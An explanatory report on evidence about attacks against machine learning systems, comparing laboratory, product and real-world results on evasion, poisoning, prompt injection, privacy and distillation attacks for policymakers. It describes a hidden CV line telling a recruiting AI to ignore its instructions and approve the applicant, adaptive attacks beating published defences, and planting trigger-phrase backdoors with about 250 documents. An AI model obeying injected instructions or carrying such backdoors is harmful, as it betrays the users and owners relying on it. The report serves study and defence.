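# Evidence on attacks against machine learning systems and its use in policy

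## What is an attack on a machine learning system, and what must be measured about it?

An attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, make it reveal information, or copy it, against the interest of its owner or users. Examples include spammers wording an email to get past a filter and a firm training its own chatbot on the answers of a rival's chatbot without permission. Computer scientists have studied these attacks for about two decades under the name adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

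Governments now write rules about the same attacks. Such a rule relies on the claims that someone could carry out the attack, that people do carry it out, and that it harms someone. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

### How a model is trained and used

A machine learning model learns its rules from examples, unlike ordinary software, whose rules a programmer writes. To build a spam filter, developers collect training data, in this case a large number of emails that people have already labeled as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers test the model on emails not used in training and, if the error rate is low enough, use it to filter new mail. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot,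 is trained in a similar way on a far greater scale. Its training data is text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

An attacker can interfere while the model is being trained or after it has gone into use. The model is rarely the whole system, so fooling it does not necessarily defeat the system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe a typical arrangement in which software prepares the input, the model scores it, and other software or a human analyst decides what to do with the score. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, a network intrusion detector may divert traffic that matches a known signature before any machine learning is applied.

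### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a scammer who builds a fake bank login page may crop or blur the bank's logo so that a phishing detector fails to recognise it. Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, usually by calculation, to cause such errors. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on fixed inputs, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the error. Real scammers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that the people who got past one commercial phishing detector used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of such calculation.

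Poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from incoming mail, so attackers could try to skew what it learned. In about 2016 they sent it millions of emails so that their later malicious mail would get through. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also cite work in which an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

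In a prompt injection attack on a language model, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows them. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden line telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, which it does. Programmers can now remove a similar weakness in databases by keeping instructions and data separate. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

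A privacy attack uses a model to learn about its training data, either by testing whether a particular record was included or by recovering the content of records. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease and lets outsiders query it. An outsider who establishes that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease. The simplest test measures the model's error on a record. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training data, but does not prove it.

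In a distillation attack, a developer trains a rival model on large numbers of another model's answers without permission. For example, a software company might subscribe to a competitor's financial-analysis assistant, ask it hundreds of thousands of questions, and train a cheaper product on the replies. Distillation itself is routine, since developers often train small models on the answers of their own large ones. Whether it is an attack depends on permission, which is more a matter of contract than of technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls the same practice "model extraction", a term NIST's taxonomy uses for recovering a model's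 architecture or parameters. Google adds that the risk falls on developers and service providers, and not typically on ordinary users.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack, and in seven of them the attacker violates no technical limit on access. The attacker sends in images, posts or questions, as any user might. This makes attacks hard to count, because a query that tests for a patient's record can look much like any other query.

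### Attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with them

Criminals also use AI to attack other targets, which is a separate subject. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google believes they developed the exploit with the help of an AI model. The target was ordinary software, so this was not an attack on a machine learning system. A deepfake (a convincing AI-made image, video or voice of a person) is likewise only a tool when it deceives a relative on the telephone, but using one to deceive a face recognition check is also an attack on a machine learning system.

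A count of attacks on machine learning systems should exclude attacks that only use AI as a tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable ones) from the advanced hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks. The same report described groups backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using AI for research, targeting and phishing. Including the phishing in a total for "AI attacks" would greatly overstate what these groups had done to the models themselves. The count should also exclude accidents. Siva Kumar and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from failures that involve no adversary, such as a vision system that cannot cope with a tilted or noisy image.

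### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues add the attacker's strategy, which is how the attacker uses knowledge and ability to reach the goal. The applicant with the doctored CV wants an interview. They know very little, perhaps only that many employers now use language models, and can submit one document, once, without seeing the score. A researcher testing the same recruiting software might have a copy of the model and be free to try thousands of variants. Both could truthfully report that prompt injection works, but their reports would describe attackers with very different knowledge and abilities.

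Researchers usually sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers it returns, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. White-box tests deliberately assume a strong attacker to find out how a system fares in the worst case. Black-box tests are closer to an outsider's position. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

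Whether 1,000 queries is a small number depends on the system. It may well be small for an attack on a cloud service that labels any picture a customer uploads, but a spammer on Facebook gets less useful feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that users of such a platform may not learn whether the system acted on a post, when or why, and that any feedback may come late or from another component. An attack that needs 1,000 clear answers may then be impossible in practice, even if it always succeeds in the laboratory.

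### Feasibility, incidence and harm

Feasibility is whether an attacker with specified capabilities can succeed, and how much money and effort that takes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or targets in a test on which the attack achieves its goal. Incidence is how often attacks are attempted or succeed against systems in use. It must be expressed as a rate, such as attacks per million decisions. Harm is the resulting loss of money, privacy or safety.

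An attack that is feasible may still be rare, mainly for economic reasons. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not its primary concern. Berlin argued that a criminal's main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than computing the adversarial examples. Many other attacks already got past detectors, so Berlin saw little reason to prioritize this one. Researchers reply that nobody can rule out capable attackers targeting the models later, which is a fair point but does not show how common such attacks are now.

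In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. This is a forecast of incidence, and even a high laboratory success rate could not have supported it.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about attacks comes in four grades: a laboratory demonstration, a test on a real product, an attempt observed in use, and a measured loss.

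In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model under conditions that they control. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers corrupted 8% of the training data for a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. Such a result shows that a weakness exists and how badly it can affect the model. It does not show whether an outsider could tamper with 8% of a hospital's data, or whether a doctor or pharmacist would catch the altered dose. Much of the research literature offers evidence of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on such attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that 80% used benchmarks, the field's standard datasets, in their experiments.

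A test on a real product removes some of these doubts. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real system. Others evaded an AI malware detector from the company Cylance. These tests show that the rest of the product did not stop the attack, at least in the version tested, but not that anyone with a motive has done the same. Vassilev and colleagues write that these and similar demonstrations "did not result in attacks in the wild", which probably means that nobody has reported any.

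Attempts observed against systems in use show that attackers exist and which methods they prefer. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of somebody else. This count doesn't give a rate without the total number of checks. It also leaves out attempts that the service didn't notice, which would include any disguise that worked perfectly. Incident databases also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

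A measured loss is the only grade that bears directly on harm, and it is the hardest to obtain. One possible example also involves ID.me. US federal prosecutors alleged in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past its checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. That figure covers the whole scheme, and attributing a share of it to the evasion would require knowing what the man could have obtained without it. A single case also can't show how common such losses are.

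The grades address different questions, and a careful experiment can be sounder than a careless incident report with a higher grade. The American non-profit MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it began to label each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these labels. The scale has no level for measured loss, and it gives the same "realized" label to a technique that attackers used once and one they use every day.

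Grades of evidence are easily lost when one document summarises another. NIST's taxonomy opens with well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. It later explains that researchers carried out the road-sign attack by putting black and white stickers on signs. In May 2026 the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), written for people who follow AI policy, listed the swerving cars and misread signs as "real-world failures". NIST's opening suggests the same reading. A policymaker who saw only the OECD entry could easily mistake a researchers' demonstration for a record of accidents on the road.

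### Why a success rate is not enough

An invented example shows how the quantities combine. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, such as whether to grant refunds. Attackers target 0.01% of the decisions, 40% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs £500.

Yearly loss = decisions × attacked share × success rate × loss per success

= 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.40 × £500 = £20,000

This is the amount to compare with the price of a defence. Suppose the success rate comes from good tests, but nobody has measured the attacked share, which could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%.

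| Share of decisions attacked | Attacks a year | Successes a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 4 | £2,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 40 | £20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 400 | £200,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 | £2,000,000 |

More laboratory work would hardly narrow this range, because much less of the uncertainty comes from the success rate than from incidence. Even if researchers knew only that the success rate was between 20% and 80%, the loss at an attacked share of 0.01% would be between £10,000 and £40,000, a factor of four. Incidence is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

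The formula also treats the attacked share and the success rate as unrelated, but attackers who weigh costs will tend to go where attacks succeed, so a defence that halves the success rate may cut the loss by more than half. The £500 is also an average. Forty successful attacks that cost £500 each produce the same total loss as thirty-nine that cost nothing and one that costs £20,000, but in the second case a few years of records could easily miss the one large loss.

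## How often do attacks succeed in controlled tests?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and developers published attack success rates for language models ranging from zero to 100%. Some models resist attack much better than others, but a large part of this range arises because the tests gave attackers different amounts of knowledge, time and feedback and counted successes differently. Most of the strong measurements concern prompt injection against agents, systems that let a language model act for its user by reading email, browsing websites or running code. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may send somebody the user's files, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only give a bad answer.

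### Attacks designed around a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break twelve published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers out of the model. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

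The defences' inventors had mostly tested them with static attacks, which use a fixed list of known attack texts, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used an adaptive attack, in which a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the defended system's responses, and kept and revised the most promising candidates. One defence they tested, Spotlighting, marks out the text that the model should trust. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents, static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time and the adaptive attack more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rates were 2% for static attacks and 96% for the adaptive attack. The researchers also tested four filters, separate models that screen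 text for signs of an attack. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found the same effect nine months earlier in a smaller exercise. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks at the time, and the strongest of these succeeded against it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on one set of user tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for, so a real attacker might not need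 to know much about the workplace.

The October version resisted the old attacks far better than the previous version. Testing it only against those attacks would have measured the improvement correctly but not revealed the remaining weakness.

### Public competitions

Competitions use people instead of a search program to find attacks. The company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, in which participants win prizes for finding weaknesses in AI systems with the developers' consent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, such as a shopping assistant or an agent with access to medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of misbehaviour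 that the organisers had set as a goal. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks addressed to the agent directly.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the winning attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single query elicited between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries elicited close to 100% from most models. The ten-query figure applies to an attacker who starts with a stock of attacks that have already worked, so it is weak evidence of how long a beginner would need.

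A later contest produced much lower rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models, and found that 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario. At least one attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

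For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas by the end. More capable models were not much harder to attack successfully. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science exam, which with 13 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

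CAISI helped to analyse this contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model for their agents. That seems reasonable for large differences between models, since all 13 faced the same crowd of attackers under the same rules. But Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute numbers as measures of security in real deployments.

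### Figures for recent models

Developers publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the May figures for Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, "safeguards" are protections that the developer adds around the model.

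| Model | What the attacker faced | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, no safeguards | 0% in 200 tries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 tries |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no safeguards | 31.5% per try |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% per try |
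| GPT-5.6 Sol | User's own attempts to override the rules | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |

Attack success rates have fallen where a developer has repeated the same test on different models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Success also depends a good deal on where the attack is placed. Hidden instructions worked about 75 times as often as direct attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two tests used different attacks.

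Newer models appear to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but also reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim concerns users who misuse the model and doesn't establish how it handles hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, less than six months after the Opus 4.8 card. At this pace, a success rate in a policy document will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

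### What repeated tries do to a low rate

A rate of 2% or 3% per try sounds reassuring, but an attacker may be able to try again. Suppose that each try has a 2% chance of success and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. With p for the chance per try and n for the number of tries:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

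The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. An average of 2% could also arise because a few targets are weak and the rest are solid, and an attacker who keeps trying a solid one will keep failing. An attacker who learns from failures, however, will do better on later tries. The table shows four invented cases in which the first try on a randomly chosen target has a 2% chance of success.

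| What lies behind the 2% | Chance of success within 50 tries on one target |
|---|---|
| Every try on every target has a 2% chance | 64% |
| One target in ten yields to 20% of tries, the rest never yield | 10% |
| One target in fifty always yields, the rest never do | 2% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance doubles to 4% after 25 tries | 78% |

If targets differ and the attacker does not learn, the true figure is always lower than the formula gives. An attacker who doesn't care which target is hit can avoid this by trying once on each of 50 randomly chosen targets, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success even in the third case. Products built on the same model may also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on many others.

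In real tests, the outcomes of repeated attempts are strongly dependent. Against Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface and no safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. The success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, whereas independent attempts would have passed that level after eight. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, a level that independent attempts would have reached on the second attempt. This is probably because some tasks succeeded almost at once and others hardly ever did. A single-attempt rate therefore understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, but a calculation that assumes independence can badly overstate it, so testers have to measure it with repeated attempts.

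### Why rates from different tests cannot simply be compared

Nasr and colleagues report two very different success rates for attacks on the same defence, MELON, which runs an agent twice to check whether its actions come from the user's request or from something the agent has read. Their search program beat MELON 95% of the time when it had information about how the defence worked. In their competition, which had more than 500 participants, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, but participants found 69 attacks that worked. The search program's rate reflects what it found after many revisions, whereas the competition rate includes every failed draft. The two tests also used different underlying models.

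The same competition shows that the success rate per submission can be an unreliable measure of a defence. When participants attacked an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded. When a filter called PromptGuard was in place, 23.8% did. The rate probably rose because different people took part in the two challenges, or because the same people had practised by the time they faced the filter, rather than because the filter helped them.

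The success rate in the contest that Zou and colleagues describe is similarly ambiguous. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but the organisers published an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions. For attacks with many variants, the rate also depends on whether a tester reports one variant or all of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough (2026)* examined two families of jailbreak on three models. The share of test prompts on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share on which the best single variant succeeded.

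The choice of tasks can change an attack's success rate even when the model stays the same. CAISI's average of 57% covers five tasks, including making the agent send a harmless email and making it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Replacing the harder tasks with easier ones would raise the average but, if anything, reduce the danger to the user. One jailbreak study reported its highest success rate, above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. *Comparison requires valid measurement (2026)* argues that these requests did not represent behaviour the policy was meant to prevent, so a model that answered them hadn't necessarily failed.

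The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks (2026)*, researchers put the same unaltered requests to a model several times. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, 50% when another language model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Changing the evaluation procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

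In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the requirement to hide the attack greatly lowered success rates. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro made the agent take the harmful action, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its final answer, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that about 2% of attempts led to the harmful action, while 0.5% counted as successes. Counting only the harmful action, which may be what matters most to a company whose agent has deleted its files, reduces the gap between the two models from seventeenfold to roughly eightfold.

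Automatic judges can also score attacks wrongly. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attack programs learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but did not test the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

Finally, an attack may suit one model better than another. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, published in November, includes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack agents at chosen points in 85 recorded tasks. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. The report advises caution in comparing models because an attacker trained on one company's models may find fewer weaknesses in another's. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 used only known attacks and reported a robustness score in which higher is better.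 A buyer can't tell which product is safer by comparing that score with Anthropic's browser figures.

Even figures from one company may not be comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 17.8% in February on a graphical interface test, and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% in May on a browser test. The higher rate doesn't show that security declined, because the tests were different and Opus 4.8 did better than older Claude models on the browser test. Comparisons are most reliable when one tester uses the same attacks, targets, number of tries and judge throughout. Even then, an old set of attacks may make a new model look more secure than it is, as CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

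### Poisoning: how many documents does an attacker need?

The most useful recent result on poisoning is expressed as a number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger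 phrase. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger, on a scale where an increase of 50 meant visibly garbled output.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no real difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

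The team found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another made a finished model comply with harmful requests. The researchers planted this one during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

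These results do not show that 250 documents can compromise any chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach an agent to steal data in particular circumstances. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, whereas one openly available model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed has 235 billion. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

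The experiment also assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training data. This is plausible, because Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training datasets. However, developers who filter their data might remove some of the documents. The study still shows that a large training set is a poor reason to consider a model safe from this attack.

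### The case for worst-case testing, and its limit

All the adaptive tests above assume an attacker with ample skill, money or information. A good argument for this assumption is that a developer has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack, and the attacker can study the defence and keep trying. Nasr and colleagues point out that testers in computer security have long judged defences against the strongest attacker they can devise. Researchers working on adversarial examples came to the same view slowly, as variants of simple, known attacks defeated one published defence after another.

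A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a single success proves that a defence can be broken, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers didn't try the right attacks. How much a low success rate shows about a defence therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Testing with the automated search alone would have made almost a third of those scenarios look safe.

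The tests gave attackers a lot of help. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Against some other defences, they ran 32 sessions of five tries for each target. A job applicant who submits a doctored CV has neither advantage. The researchers say they studied whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their results don't show what an attack would cost. A defence that fails 95% of the time against them might still make an attack too expensive for most criminals. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

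Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for. They call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message. This is right with respect to access, but the rates average over all attempts, including clumsy ones. When the researchers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models, the success rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for the most susceptible model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. An attacker who started with that collection would do considerably better than the contest's averages suggest.

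Worst-case tests show what a capable attacker could do, but not how many such attackers there are or what they would choose to attack. Even the success rate used to estimate yearly losses depends on who the attackers are. For an agent protected by MetaSecAlign, the rate its owner experiences may be close to the static figure of 2% if most attackers paste in old attacks from the internet, or closer to 96% if most have the skill and patience to adapt. With the same number of attacks and the same loss per success, using the higher rate makes the estimated loss 48 times as large.

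## Do test results hold for systems in everyday use?

In most tests, the attacker faces a model with at most one defence, but in a working product the attacker must also get past the software and people around the model. Laboratory success rates have usually been a poor predictor of real-world risk for classifiers that sort images, spam and malware. Test results are closer to real-world risk for language-model agents, because outsiders can easily get text in front of an agent and can write the attack in plain words. The damage still depends largely on what the agent's owner lets it do.

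### The layers around a model

In December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam defence as having four layers. When a spammer tries to post a pornographic image with a link, the automation layer checks whether a script or bot is doing the posting. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The activity layer looks for behaviour that separates spammers from ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast. Only the application layer examines the content, for example to find nudity or hate speech. Researchers usually attack the deep learning models (large neural networks) in this layer.

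Facebook's automation layer is meant to stop the rapid, repeated querying that many black-box attacks depend on. Spammers also get little useful feedback, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Facebook's layers of defense share information, so an account that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, may get a lower posting limit.

If a doctored image fools the content model 90% of the time and 10% of attempts get through the other three layers, the spammer succeeds 9% of the time. These figures are invented, because the case study doesn't measure how many spammers each layer stops. Testing only the model can also miss attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite researchers who made real self-driving cars stop for flat "phantom" figures of people, even though the cars' software responded as its developers intended.

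A test on Gmail produced one result for a model and another for the system around it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a model that identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files without breaking the files. They had white-box access, which was realistic because Google had published the same model that Gmail was running.

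The evidence on Gmail as a whole is a single demonstration, in which the researchers got a malicious PDF delivered to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and they had to get around several other checks on file types. The demonstration shows that malware could pass all of Gmail's layers, but the 90% figure doesn't measure what share of malware would have done so. Google has since deployed a hardened version of the model. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes evades it 20% of the time.

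### What researchers tested from 2019 to 2021

Academic research rarely targets systems in everyday use, such as Gmail. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. They also found that 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious motive, and 27% didn't mention costs.

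The emphasis on images probably made attacks look easier than they are elsewhere. An attacker can change almost any pixel slightly and still have a picture, whereas a malware file has to run after the change and a phishing page has to look right to its victim. Many companies also keep their data in tables and may not use deep learning on it. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound, but a problem arises when someone treats the whole collection as a survey of the dangers to systems in use. They also found a growing number of papers that limited what the attacker knew or how many queries they could make.

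### Queries are a poor measure of effort

Limiting queries makes a test more realistic, but a low query count does not mean that an attack takes little effort. In a contest in August and September 2021, participants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. After each query, a detector returned the probability that the page was phishing. The winner was the participant who used the fewest queries among those who got every page past every detector.

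Four teams succeeded. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the 42nd and last day. A lone contestant came third with 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners used 47% fewer queries than the lone contestant but took seven times as many person-days (84 compared with 12), counting every elapsed day for each person.

These are calendar days rather than hours of work, so the difference in effort could be much smaller. The winners took a "wait-and-see" approach, watching how the others were doing. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily, but when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred queries, they relied instead on expert knowledge of how web pages work. The team in fourth place made 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method that needed little human effort.

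The easiest of these attacks depends on the target. The Kaspersky team's method might be the only one that works against a service that blocks repeated queries. If the service doesn't limit queries, a criminal would probably prefer to let a program run overnight. Real phishers may need neither method, since those in the company logs mentioned earlier managed with cropped and blurred logos.

### Do attackers have the access that research assumes?

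Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked on AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that let outsiders both access the model itself and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. For black-box evasion, 34.6% described a system that gave outsiders the access they would need.

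The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table shows the answers alongside the number of queries needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion. A further 19.1% of respondents didn't answer.

| Queries | Papers whose attack needs this many | Respondents whose system allows this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
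| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | 15.6% |

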